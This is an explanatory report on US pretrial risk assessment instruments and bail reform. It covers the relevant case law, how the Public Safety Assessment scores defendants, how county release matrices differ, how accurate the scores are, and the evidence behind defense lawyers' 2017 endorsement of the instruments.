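# Pretrial risk scores and US bail reform: the arguments of defenders, civil rights advocates and legislators, and the evidence

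## What is bail, and why did reformers turn to risk scores?

Bail is the set of conditions under which a person accused of a crime may stay out of jail until the case ends. Americans usually use the word to mean money, because money has long been the main way US courts get defendants to return to court. Since the early 2010s, many courts have added a pretrial risk assessment instrument, a fixed formula that turns facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, into a score. The score reflects the chance that a released defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest, and the judge sees it before deciding on release. Reformers promoted these instruments as a replacement for money bail, but by 2020 many civil rights groups that also wanted to end money bail had come out against them.

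### From arrest to trial

In January 2021, Gerald Kowalczyk, a disabled and homeless 55-year-old in San Mateo, California, found a credit card on the ground and used it to buy a $7 cheeseburger. According to his lawyers, he soon changed his mind, asked for a refund, and left without the food when the manager refused. Police arrested him on charges that included identity theft and petty theft. The Marshall Project's *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State's Bail System?* (2026) reports what happened next in the case.

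After an arrest, officers book the person into a local jail. In most places the first court appearance comes 24 to 48 hours later (Dobbie and Yang, 2021, *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*). The hearing can last from ten seconds to a few minutes. The defendant often appears by video from the jail while the judge reviews the charge and the criminal record and perhaps asks a question or two. A prosecutor or defense lawyer may speak, if one is there.

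The judge then has four options. The mildest is release on recognizance, where the defendant goes home on a promise to return to court. The second is release with nonmonetary conditions, such as regular check-ins with a pretrial officer, drug testing, an order to stay away from the victim, or an electronic monitor. The third is money bail. A defendant must pay or guarantee "secured" bail before leaving jail, but owes the money on an unsecured bond only after breaking its terms. The last is preventive detention, where the judge refuses release after finding that no conditions would suffice.

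Defendants who lack the cash for secured bail can pay a commercial bail bondsman to guarantee the full amount. The fee is generally 10 to 20 percent of the bail and is nonrefundable, whatever the outcome of the case. Some courts, including many in California and Texas, take the starting bail amount from a bail schedule, which lists amounts by offense.

Kowalczyk had more than 60 prior convictions and a long history of breaking release conditions, and the instrument placed him in its highest risk category. The judge set bail at $75,000. At the usual rates, a bondsman would have charged at least $7,500, and Kowalczyk was homeless. When he asked for a lower amount, the judge refused and revoked bail entirely. He spent six months in jail, pleaded no contest to misdemeanor identity theft, and went free without a trial. Dobbie and Yang report that nearly 70 percent of detained defendants in Philadelphia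 and Miami likewise serve no further time once their case is over, and more than 40 percent are not convicted.

### Flight, danger and the Constitution

When deciding whether to release a defendant, a court may consider the risk of flight, which is the older ground, and the risk that the defendant will hurt someone. In *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), a trial court had set bail at $50,000 each for twelve people charged under the Smith Act, a law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. To justify the amount, the government showed only that four other people convicted under the same law in another district had forfeited their bail. The U.S. Supreme Court found this improper, holding that bail is "excessive" under the Eighth Amendment when it exceeds an amount reasonably calculated to ensure that the defendant appears at trial, and that courts must base the amount on standards relevant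 to that particular defendant.

*Stack* did not give defendants a right to bail they could afford. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson accepted that some defendants would flee and called this "a calculated risk" that the law takes. But he added that a defendant has a right only to the chance to make bail in a reasonable amount, not to whatever bail he can manage. An amount can be reasonable for the charge and still be far more than a poor defendant can pay, and courts kept setting bail at such amounts for decades.

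The 1951 decision also bears on risk scores. The government had used the behavior of four other people to predict what twelve defendants would do. A risk score also relies on other people's behavior, but on that of many more people, with records similar to the defendant's. In *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, the computer scientists Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) argue that the formula treats a defendant as one of a group, and that a judge must still hear what sets this person apart.

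The Bail Reform Act of 1984 brought danger into federal bail law by allowing judges to detain defendants when no conditions of release will reasonably assure the safety of other people. Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, challenged the Act and lost. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such detention is regulation rather than punishment, because Congress meant to prevent crimes by people on release. The majority also read *Stack* narrowly, as requiring bail to match the concern about flight when that is the government's only concern. It found nothing in the Eighth Amendment that stops Congress from pursuing public safety as well.

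The opinion relies heavily on the Act's safeguards. Prosecutors can seek detention only in certain kinds of serious case. They must prove danger by clear and convincing evidence at a full hearing, where the defendant may have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. The judge must give written reasons, and the defendant can appeal immediately. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "in our society liberty is the norm" and detention before trial is the limited exception. He also repeated the Court's earlier view that there is nothing "inherently unattainable" about predicting crime. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that jailing people for what they might do is incompatible with the presumption of innocence.

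The defendants in *Salerno* challenged the statute as a whole, so the majority needed to find only that its procedures were adequate for at least some defendants. The majority did not say how likely a future crime must be before a court may detain someone, or how much weight a statistical forecast would carry.

States can give defendants more protection than this. In April 2026 the California Supreme Court held unanimously in Kowalczyk's case that the state constitution gives most defendants a right to release before trial. Judges there may not block release by setting bail at an amount the defendant can show is impossible to pay, and they may deny bail only in a few categories listed in the constitution, mostly violent offenses. Indiana voters, by contrast, approved a constitutional amendment in November (Lamb, *Indiana Voters Back Tougher Bail Standards as Chicago Keeps Soft-on-Crime Judge*,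 2026). It lets judges deny bail to any defendant whom the state proves too dangerous to release (Indiana Capital Chronicle, *What you need to know about the bail amendment on your ballot*, 2026).

### The case against money bail

The basic objection to money bail is that a harmless defendant can stay in jail for lack of savings that would free a dangerous one within hours. Even small sums can keep people in jail. In New York City in 2013, 46% of non-felony defendants with bail of $500 or less stayed in jail until their cases ended, as did 30% of felony defendants, according to figures that Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2016) cite in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*. They note that some of those people may have chosen not to pay, for instance because they expected to plead guilty and serve time anyway. Still, most detained defendants are very poor. Dobbie and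 Yang put average annual income at $4,524 among those in Philadelphia and Miami, while the Prison Policy Initiative's *Mass Incarceration* (2026) gives the national median bail as $10,000.

*Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng 2026), the latest report from the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, counts 450,700 people without a conviction in local jails in mid-2024. They made up 68% of everyone in those jails, up from 59% ten years earlier. The share rose mostly because the number of convicted inmates fell by about a third, while the number of unconvicted inmates rose only slightly, from roughly 440,000. The official count includes some people in jail for reasons other than a current charge. Wagner (2026), of the Prison Policy Initiative, a group that campaigns against mass incarceration, counts 426,000 people awaiting trial in local jails and another 24,000 in the federal system.

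It is harder to show that detention itself does harm. People jailed before trial have worse outcomes than people who are released, but this could be because judges detain the riskier defendants. Two studies from the 2010s found ways to separate the effect of detention from those differences in risk.

Heaton and colleagues studied hundreds of thousands of misdemeanor cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. More than half of misdemeanor defendants there stayed in jail. The study compared detained and released defendants with the same bail amount and similar charges, records and demographics. As a check, it also used the timing of arrests, which affects how easily a person can get bail money but has nothing to do with guilt, and the results were similar. Detention raised the chance of a conviction by 14 percentage points (25%) and the chance of a jail sentence by 17 points (43%).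 Eighteen months after the hearing, detained defendants had accumulated 30% more felonies and 20% more misdemeanors than comparable released defendants.

The other study, by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, covered more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, where courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges are stricter than others, so similar defendants can be released or detained depending on the judge, and the researchers used those differences to estimate the effects of release. The American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) reports that release cut the chance of a guilty outcome by 14 percentage points, mostly because guilty pleas fell by 10.8 points. Detained people were also nearly 10 points less likely to hold a formal job afterwards. Dobbie and Yang estimate that a person detained for just three days loses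 about $29,000 in earnings and benefits over a working life, though they warn that the underlying estimates are noisy.

Detention leads to more guilty pleas because prosecutors routinely offer people jailed on minor charges a sentence of time served, or probation, in return for a plea. Pleading guilty is then the quickest way home, even for innocent people. The evidence on later offending is less settled. The Harris County study found that detention increased future crime, but Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found no net effect. Their estimates apply to defendants about whom judges disagree, who are probably the group whose treatment a new release policy would change most.

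### Why a score looked like the answer

Risk scores followed two earlier waves of bail reform. In the 1960s, a national movement persuaded many courts to release defendants on recognizance instead of requiring money, and in the 1970s and 1980s, legislators directed judges to consider public safety. But courts later returned to money bail. Heaton and colleagues cite federal figures showing that money bail rose from 24% of pretrial releases in the early 1990s to 42% in 2002–2004, while recognizance fell from 41% to 23%. They attribute this partly to political pressure, because judges are criticized when someone they release commits a violent crime but rarely face consequences for setting bail that a defendant can't afford.

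A risk score seemed to help because it gave judges a reason for release other than money, and one they could point to if a case went wrong. It also directly addressed the two risks the law allows a court to consider, which a list of bail amounts by offense does only crudely.

Risk scores also appealed to reformers as a check on judges' intuition. Judges made bail decisions in minutes, with wide discretion, and the results varied in ways that were hard to defend. Dobbie and Yang note that Harris County was 34 percent more likely to detain Black defendants than white defendants with the same observable characteristics, while the gap in Baltimore County, Maryland, was close to zero. Research using randomly assigned judges attributed such disparities to racial bias and to statistical discrimination, in which judges use race as a stand-in for risk. A formula would at least apply the same rule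 to everyone, and outsiders could inspect it. Moore and colleagues still hold out that hope, provided that the inputs exclude factors that track race or income and that defendants can see how the formula works.

Supporters now argue for risk scores more cautiously than they did at first. *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends that states require a score at the earliest bail decision, in place of offense-based schedules. It also recommends regularly checking scores against what released defendants later did, and never using a score as the sole basis for detention. Kowalczyk's case suggests why the caution is needed. Courts can use a score alongside money bail as easily as in place of it, and his judge had a score and still set bail at $75,000.

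Five groups recur in the dispute. Public defenders and private defense lawyers had opposed preventive detention for years, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers filed a brief on Salerno's side in 1987. Civil rights groups brought many of the lawsuits against money bail, and one, Civil Rights Corps, represented Kowalczyk. Foundations paid for much of the reform work. The Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, funded the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk assessment tool. The MacArthur Foundation has backed jail reduction in more than 50 cities and counties through its Safety and Justice Challenge, according to the CUNY Institute for State & Local Governance's *Ten Years of Advancing Safety and Justice*. Legislators of both parties wrote the bills. The bail industry opposed nearly all of these groups. Its income depends on secured money bail, and Heaton and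 colleagues call its lobby "a potent political force".

### Timeline

- 2011: Kentucky passes a law requiring courts to consider a risk score in release decisions.
- 2013: Kentucky's courts begin using the PSA.
- 2015: The MacArthur Foundation starts the Safety and Justice Challenge.
- January 2017: New Jersey largely replaces money bail with a system that uses the PSA.
- April 2017: A federal judge in Houston issues an injunction against Harris County's misdemeanor bail system.
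- 2017: National defense-lawyer groups endorse scores, and a bipartisan bill in Congress backs them as a replacement for money bail.
- July 2018: More than 100 civil rights and community groups issue a joint statement against the use of scores.
- 2019: Defense groups attach conditions to their support.
- November 2020: California voters reject a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment.
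- March 2021: The California Supreme Court rules in the *Humphrey* case that judges may not use money bail to jail people for being poor.
- September 2023: Illinois ends money bail, under a law its legislature passed in 2021.
- August 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against "cashless bail".
- April 2026: The California Supreme Court decides *Kowalczyk*.
- November 2026: Indiana voters widen judges' power to deny bail.

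## How does a pretrial risk score work?

To calculate a pretrial risk score, a staff member usually looks up a few facts about the defendant, gives each fact a fixed number of points, adds up the points, and converts the total into a category or a place on a short scale. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a pretrial instrument, and nearly 50 percent had introduced one within the previous five years.

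The PSA is the easiest score to examine because its full formula is public. Researchers completed it in 2013, and by 2020 dozens of jurisdictions had adopted it, including three entire states (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, a project of the Center for Effective Public Policy, now publishes the PSA and helps courts use it.

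### Nine facts and their points

The nine facts are the defendant's age and eight items about current charges and past record. They are used to predict three outcomes separately: failure to appear, rearrest for any offense, and rearrest for a violent offense. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The project's current page, *How the PSA Works*, lists the same nine facts.

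| Fact | Failure to appear | Rearrest | Violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanor conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Past felony conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Past violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
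| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date before that | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

*One point in all, whether the person has one kind of conviction or both.

Software then converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk.

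| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-to-appear points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| Rearrest points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

The third total becomes a yes or a no. Four points or more produce a "violence flag", and anything less produces none.

The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) takes many pages to define "pending charge" and "missed court date." Under its rules, staff may use only adult criminal and court records, not juvenile records or anything the defendant tells them. The score does not use race or gender. A charge is pending only if the person was already out awaiting the outcome of an earlier case when the new offense allegedly took place, though a case in a deferred prosecution program also counts. A missed court date counts only if the court responded to it, for instance with a warrant. It still counts if the case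 later collapsed, but not if the person was in jail that day. Two violent convictions from a single incident count as two.

The project's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand, to avoid arithmetic errors, and require every report to show the result for each of the nine facts as well as the scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where Greiner and colleagues studied the PSA, staff took a list of new arrestees from the jail each morning, searched state and national databases, and completed 15 to 30 assessments before the afternoon hearings.

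### One defendant, scored twice

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for a nonviolent theft. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date from last year. No court has ever sentenced him to jail.

For failure to appear, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date. These four points convert to a score of 4. For rearrest, he gets two points for his age, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed date. These seven points convert to a score of 5. For violent rearrest, he gets one point for the pending charge and one for the conviction, and these two points are too few for a flag.

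Without the pending charge, his failure-to-appear total would fall from four points to three, but his score would stay at 4 because both totals convert to a 4. His rearrest total would fall from seven points to four, lowering that score from 5 to 3.

The pending charge raises the man's rearrest score so much because it carries more points than any other single fact, and more than a felony conviction and a misdemeanor conviction together. No court has yet decided that charge. With the charge still pending, his score would fall to 4 if police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, or rise to 6, the top of the scale, if he had once served a jail sentence.

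### How a score becomes a recommendation

Courts use a decision framework to turn PSA scores, such as a 4 and a 5, into a release level and conditions. The publisher now calls this framework a Release Conditions Matrix. It is a grid with the failure-to-appear scores down one side, the rearrest scores across the top, and a release level in each box. A second table below the grid lists the conditions for each level. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells each jurisdiction to assemble a team, usually including judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police and jail staff. The team decides everything about the grid, including the colors of the boxes.

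The framework in Tuolumne County, California (2024), has four levels. The man's scores put him on Level 3. He would go home, get automated reminders of his court dates, and check in with pretrial staff about once a month, while the county searched monthly for new charges against him. Without the pending charge he would be on Level 2, which has the reminders and record searches but no check-ins. Whatever his scores, staff may move him up a level because of the circumstances of the offense.

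Neighboring Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* has the same success rates beside each score as Tuolumne's. A person with a rearrest score of 5, for example, is "55% likely arrest free" in both. But Calaveras put different levels in the boxes, so the same man would get different conditions there despite having the same estimated risk. He would have phone check-ins, and without the pending charge he would have only reminders and the conditions that the law imposes on everyone. The document is an undated sample, so the county's practice may differ.

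The spread is wider across the country. The table adds three more frameworks: Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) and the City of New Orleans' undated *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*.

| Framework | With the pending charge (scores 4 and 5) | Without it (scores 4 and 3) |
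|---|---|---|
| Calaveras County | Phone check-ins | Court reminders only |
| Tuolumne County | Monthly check-ins | Monthly record searches, no check-ins |
| Boone County Adult Court Services | Weekly check-ins | Check-ins at least twice a month |
| New Jersey Courts | A phone call and a meeting every other week | One phone call a month |
| City of New Orleans | Two meetings and two phone calls a month | One meeting and one phone call a month |

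An older Arizona framework, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), was stricter. Arizona staff added the two scores together. The man's total of 9 would have put him in the top band, "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended". A total of 7 would have put him in the middle of three levels of conditions. The publisher now requires courts not to combine the scores.

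The choices matter most at the top of the scale. If the man had a past jail sentence, his rearrest score would be 6. Nothing would change in Boone County, but in Tuolumne County his check-ins would have to be in person. In New Orleans he would get a detention hearing, and in New Jersey the recommendation would become "No Release Recommended" if state law allows detention for his charge. The publisher's guide excludes detention from the grid, on the grounds that state and federal law determine who is eligible for detention and that the grid becomes relevant only once a judge has decided on release.

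Frameworks also account for the seriousness of the charge, which the PSA mostly leaves out. According to the guide, a person with no record who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low. Many jurisdictions add rules for such cases. New Jersey's staff check a list of charges before they use the grid. A murder charge leads to "No Release Recommended", whatever the scores. In New Orleans, a violence flag adds one level. The guide warns against too many such exceptions because they can outweigh the scores.

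A framework does not have to eliminate money bail. In Dane County, the recommendation was either an unsecured "signature bond" or cash bail in one of three bands: up to $500, $501 to $2,500, or more than $2,500.

The grids differ partly because there is little evidence to build them on. The guide reports that court reminders improve appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent, which is why its sample frameworks offer them to everyone. Two studies found that supervision helped people at moderate or higher risk get to court, and two found that it had no effect or made outcomes worse for lower-risk people. The guide cites no good evidence that supervision reduces arrests.

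A risk score forecasts only what will happen if the court releases someone without intervening. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge also needs to know what an intervention would change. With cash bail, for example, some defendants would avoid rearrest whether or not it was imposed, and some would be rearrested either way. Bail would prevent a rearrest in a third group and cause one in a fourth. Two defendants with a score of 5 may belong to different groups, and the judge can't tell from the score which group either is in.

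### Interviews, records and trade secrets

The PSA is one of many instruments. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017) includes research on others, such as those from Colorado, Indiana and Nevada. Courts also present PSA results in different ways. Kentucky requires risk levels instead of numbers, so its version reports low, moderate or high, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

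The main difference between instruments is whether staff must interview the defendant. The instruments used in Virginia, Ohio and the federal courts all combine criminal history with facts about the person's life, such as employment and drug use. The federal one also covers education and home ownership, and Ohio's covers stability of residence. Officers learn most of this by asking the defendant. The PSA's developers wanted to avoid interviews, which Greiner and colleagues describe as expensive and "potentially legally fraught". Because the PSA relies on records, a new job or a steady home can't improve a defendant's score, and the judge learns of them only if someone raises them at the hearing.

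The makers of most widely used instruments have published their scoring rules, as have Virginia, Ohio and the federal courts, according to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021). The best-known exception is COMPAS, which Equivant (formerly Northpointe) sells to courts. It uses questionnaire answers as well as records, and the company discloses little about how the formula works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to a weighted sum, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in court.

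So even the secret instrument probably works like a checklist. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk instruments in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, in which a computer searches for complex patterns by itself. The only working example of advanced machine learning they could find in criminal risk assessment was at Pennsylvania's parole board. Wider use of machine learning may bring little benefit, because it does best with rich material such as images, sound or text, and a court has only a handful of facts about each defendant. Simulations comparing the two approaches have also had mixed results. The older formulas are far easier to explain to a defendant.

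Although the instruments are simple, the frameworks for using them vary. California Courts (2024) publish one that uses Ohio's instrument instead of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Under this framework, a court may release a defendant with a moderate score under the conditions meant for high scores if the charge is robbery, arson or domestic violence, or if the case involves a weapon.

### How researchers build and test an instrument

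Researchers start with the records of people whom courts have released. They note who missed court or was arrested again, look for recorded facts that separate those people from the rest, and estimate a weight for each fact. The PSA's developers appear to have used logistic regression, a standard method, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Logistic regression estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other facts stay the same. The developers then rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier, which is why a pending charge is worth exactly three points.

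Because a formula will always fit the data that produced it fairly well, researchers validate it by scoring a different set of released defendants and comparing the scores with what those people went on to do. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who support the use of these instruments, recommend repeating this validation at regular intervals. They also want researchers to count only what happens before the case ends, because the judge is deciding about that period, and to check results against charges or convictions as well as arrests.

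Many validations fall short of this. The original study of Ohio's instrument covered 452 cases and did not look at missed court dates, according to a comparison by the R Street Institute (2023). Two studies of the PSA in Illinois, in Kane and McLean counties, lacked statewide criminal records, so they would have missed some arrests elsewhere in the state. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* summarizes both, along with most of the other PSA studies discussed below.

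Researchers can check a score's predictions only for people who were released. In Fulton County, Georgia, 13,965 people stayed in jail for the whole pretrial period in 2017 and 2018, and nearly 40 percent of detained people had a low failure-to-appear score of 1 or 2. Nobody knows how many of them would have come back to court. If judges held them for good reasons that the formula doesn't include, such as a threat in the police report, the low scores would have been less reliable for them than for released people.

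Validation also has to be local, because the same score can mean a different chance of arrest in different places. The success rates in the two California grids come from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, and Tuolumne County says it will switch to its own data when it can. Boone County, Missouri, uses the same formula, and its grid describes the PSA as locally validated. A person with a rearrest score of 5 has a 26 percent chance of arrest there, compared with 45 percent in the California grids.

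### How accurate are the scores?

Researchers mostly measure a risk score's accuracy by its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed on release had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. The share of correct predictions can be badly misleading. If 5 percent of released defendants are arrested for violence, a formula that never predicts violence will be right 95 percent of the time, but it will identify none of the people who are arrested for it.

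Suppose a court releases five people with rearrest scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and police later arrest the two who scored 5 and 2. Pairing each of those two with each of the three who were not arrested gives six pairs. The person who scored 5 outscored all three, and the person who scored 2 outscored only the person who scored 1. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the arrested person had the higher score, with ties counting as half, so here it is four out of six, or 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

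Real instruments do about as well as this invented one. In *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, from research available by the end of 2018. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the AUC values in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

The review calls such results good to excellent, which is correct by the field's standards. R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* gives the usual bands: 0.55 to 0.63 is fair, 0.64 to 0.70 is good, and 0.71 or higher is excellent. These labels are generous, since at 0.71 the ranking is still wrong in nearly three pairs out of ten, if there are no ties.

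Newer results for the PSA are at the bottom of the range or just below it. A 2023 study of more than 20,000 released people in Fulton County found an AUC of 0.62 for failure to appear and 0.65 for both rearrest and violent rearrest. Another 2023 study in Pierce County, Washington, found an AUC of 0.61 for rearrest, 0.66 for violent rearrest, and a slightly lower value for failure to appear.

Rearrest rates can differ widely between the two ends of the scale even when the AUC is in the 0.60s. In New Jersey in 2018, 9 percent of released people with a rearrest score of 1 faced a new charge before their case ended, compared with 53 percent of those with a 6. The differences between neighboring scores are much smaller. In Fulton County, each extra point on the rearrest scale raised the odds of rearrest by 51 percent, which would turn a 20 percent chance into about 27 percent. In Kane County,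 researchers found no statistically significant difference in rearrest between people who scored 4 and people who scored 5, or between those who scored 5 and 6. Yet going from 4 to 5 would move the 21-year-old up a level in Tuolumne County, and going from 5 to 6 would change New Jersey's recommendation to one against releasing him.

The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the forecast percentages are right. If an instrument is well calibrated, about 10 percent of the people to whom it assigns a 10 percent risk will fail. Arrests could fall by half across a county without changing the ranking, and so without changing the AUC. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration, although it matters to a judge who reads "55% likely arrest free" on a grid. Whether scores are equally accurate for different racial groups is a separate question.

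Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that risk scores should not be expected to be perfect. Judges have to estimate risk with or without a score, and decades of research in many fields have found that statistical predictions beat unaided human judgment. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence comparing formulas with people in bail, sentencing and parole as mixed. Experiments usually give both the same short list of facts, which leaves out anything else a judge might learn in the courtroom. In studies of real decisions, judges have that information, but researchers must guess what the detained defendants would have done if released.

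## Why did defense lawyers endorse scores in 2017 and qualify that in 2019?

On May 10, 2017, five national organizations of defense lawyers called for validated risk scores in every US jurisdiction. They were the American Council of Chief Defenders (ACCD), whose members run public defender offices; Gideon's Promise, which trains public defenders; the National Association for Public Defense (NAPD); the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL); and the National Legal Aid & Defender Association (NLADA), to which the ACCD belongs. Their position was unusual because the people who get scored are their clients, and because NACDL had sided with Anthony Salerno in 1987 against jailing people based on a prediction.

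Defense lawyers' main concern was money bail. In *Fair and Effective Pretrial Justice Practices* (2011), the American Council of Chief Defenders, a group of heads of defender offices, had already objected that heavy reliance on money bonds falls hardest on poor and minority defendants. By 2017 several places seemed to have found a way to rely less on money bail, and risk scores were part of it.

### The argument and its evidence

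All five groups signed the text, NAPD's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They argued that the existing system already treats Black and Hispanic defendants unfairly. They also argued that validated instruments have raised release rates, including for people of color, while keeping court appearance and public safety high. They concluded that concerns about racial bias should guide how courts use and monitor the instruments, but "should not be used to deter the use of pretrial risk assessment."

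The groups argued that the existing system is unfair because Black defendants are less likely than white defendants to be released on recognizance, courts set higher bail for them, and their detention rate has historically been five times the white rate. ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA's *Joint Statement* (2019) repeats these claims, and its footnotes cite 2010 census figures and a federal table of the jail population for all three. Those sources can show that Black residents are more likely to be in jail, but not whom judges released on recognizance or how much bail they set. Studies of individual cases are better evidence, and they have found large gaps in some counties and almost none in others.

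The groups' claim that instruments raise release rates rests on evidence from four places. One is Washington, DC, where about 90 percent of arrestees go home before trial without a financial bond, and 80 percent of arrestees are Black. These figures imply a high release rate for Black defendants, because even if everyone in the remaining 10 percent were Black, seven out of eight Black arrestees would have gone home. But the groups say in the same sentence of their statement that Washington detains no one for inability to pay. A city with that rule would release many people with or without a score, and the groups offered no comparison with a time before the instrument.

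In New Jersey, similarly, defendants were released in 90 percent of cases and detained until trial in 10 percent. The state had begun using the PSA only that January, so the figures covered a few months at most. The groups acknowledged that nobody yet knew the effect on Black and Hispanic people, who had made up 71 percent of the jail population. New Jersey had largely stopped using money bail at the same time. Judges set bail in three of the 3,382 new cases in the first month, according to *The Siren Song of Objectivity*, an April 2018 column in NACDL's magazine, The Champion. We therefore can't use the early release figures to separate the effect of the score from that of the other changes.

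The Colorado example concerns dismissals, not release. Counties there added a risk assessment instrument to their pretrial services programs in 2012. Courts dismissed the cases of 34 percent of Black defendants in the programs and 21 percent of those outside them. The statement credits the programs with the difference, but defendants in the programs may have faced weaker cases or lesser charges to begin with. The National Council on Crime and Delinquency's *Racial Disparities at Pretrial and Sentencing* describes a similar pattern in national data, where defendants under pretrial supervision were more likely to have their cases dismissed. Both findings concern supervision programs, and a score is only one part of such a program.

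Colorado's instrument itself later came into dispute. According to Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *New study finds Colorado pretrial tool widens racial disparities in jails*, a University of Northern Colorado study found that the instrument scored Black people higher than white people although their odds of failing on release were nearly the same. But in Boulder Weekly's *Analyzing the risk*, Kyle Ward, one of the researchers, said that being Black did not lead to a higher score and that the racial differences appeared in the false positives and false negatives. After the ACLU of Colorado sent a letter citing the study's data, Brian Flynn (2021), chief judge in Mesa County, withdrew the county's bond guidelines but let staff keep sending judges recommendations.

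### Portland's juvenile instrument

The fourth place, Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, was the only one with before-and-after figures. According to the statement, after the county introduced a validated instrument, the release rate for Black youths rose from 44 to 51 percent at the first screening and from 24 to 33 percent at preliminary hearings. Their rate of new offenses fell from 23 to 13 percent.

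These were children, in a system whose stated mission is to find the least restrictive safe option. The county had used some version of the instrument since the mid-1990s, but nobody had validated it until Dedel and Davies checked 3,945 screenings from 2004 to 2006 for *Validating Multnomah County's Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment Instrument* (2007). The figures in the statement probably come from the version they recommended, which reduced the risk factors from 21 to six. One of the deleted items gave more points for a more serious current charge, but among released youths, those with more points on that item were less likely to fail.

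Dedel and Davies estimated that the new version would cut the share of cases scoring in the "detain" range from 25 to 15 percent and the share scoring for unconditional release from 47 to 27 percent, so many more children would go home under conditions. The score seems to have determined the outcome in fewer cases than these percentages suggest. About 65 percent of the screenings in the study involved a detained youth, but only 25 percent had a "detain" score. Overrides, automatic-detention rules and court orders presumably explain the difference. Stimson (2008) reported in *The Skanner*, a Portland newspaper, that even after the revision the county still automatically detained youths accused of crimes such as murder, rape and felony assault.

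The county's longer record also makes it hard to credit the instrument alone. In 1994 the county detained 42 percent of the minority youths whom police brought in and 32 percent of the white youths. By 2000 the rate was 22 percent for both groups, which the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Detention Reform* (2009) attributes to "a variety of reforms." The Office of Justice Programs' *Reducing Disproportionate Minority Confinement* names three: alternatives such as shelter care and a day reporting center, staff training, and the instrument. But in 2007 the gap was back, with 41 percent of minority youths and 31 percent of white youths held, according to The Skanner. The county's juvenile justice director blamed events outside the county's control, including drug cartels' use of Hispanic youths as dealers. The county had an instrument in use both when the gap closed and when it reopened. A more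 recent analysis, the Daily Emerald's *Locked out of reform*, finds that the deepest divides in youth detention in Multnomah and three other Oregon counties are racial and ethnic.

### The claim of race neutrality

The groups also argued that validation could rule out racial bias in the scores. They quoted the Arnold Foundation's statement that, at each PSA risk level in Kentucky, Black and white defendants "fail at virtually indistinguishable rates." If so, a given score indicates the same risk regardless of race, which is one test of fairness among several. An instrument can pass that test and still wrongly label a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants as high risk. The Kentucky result also doesn't show whether judges released more people.

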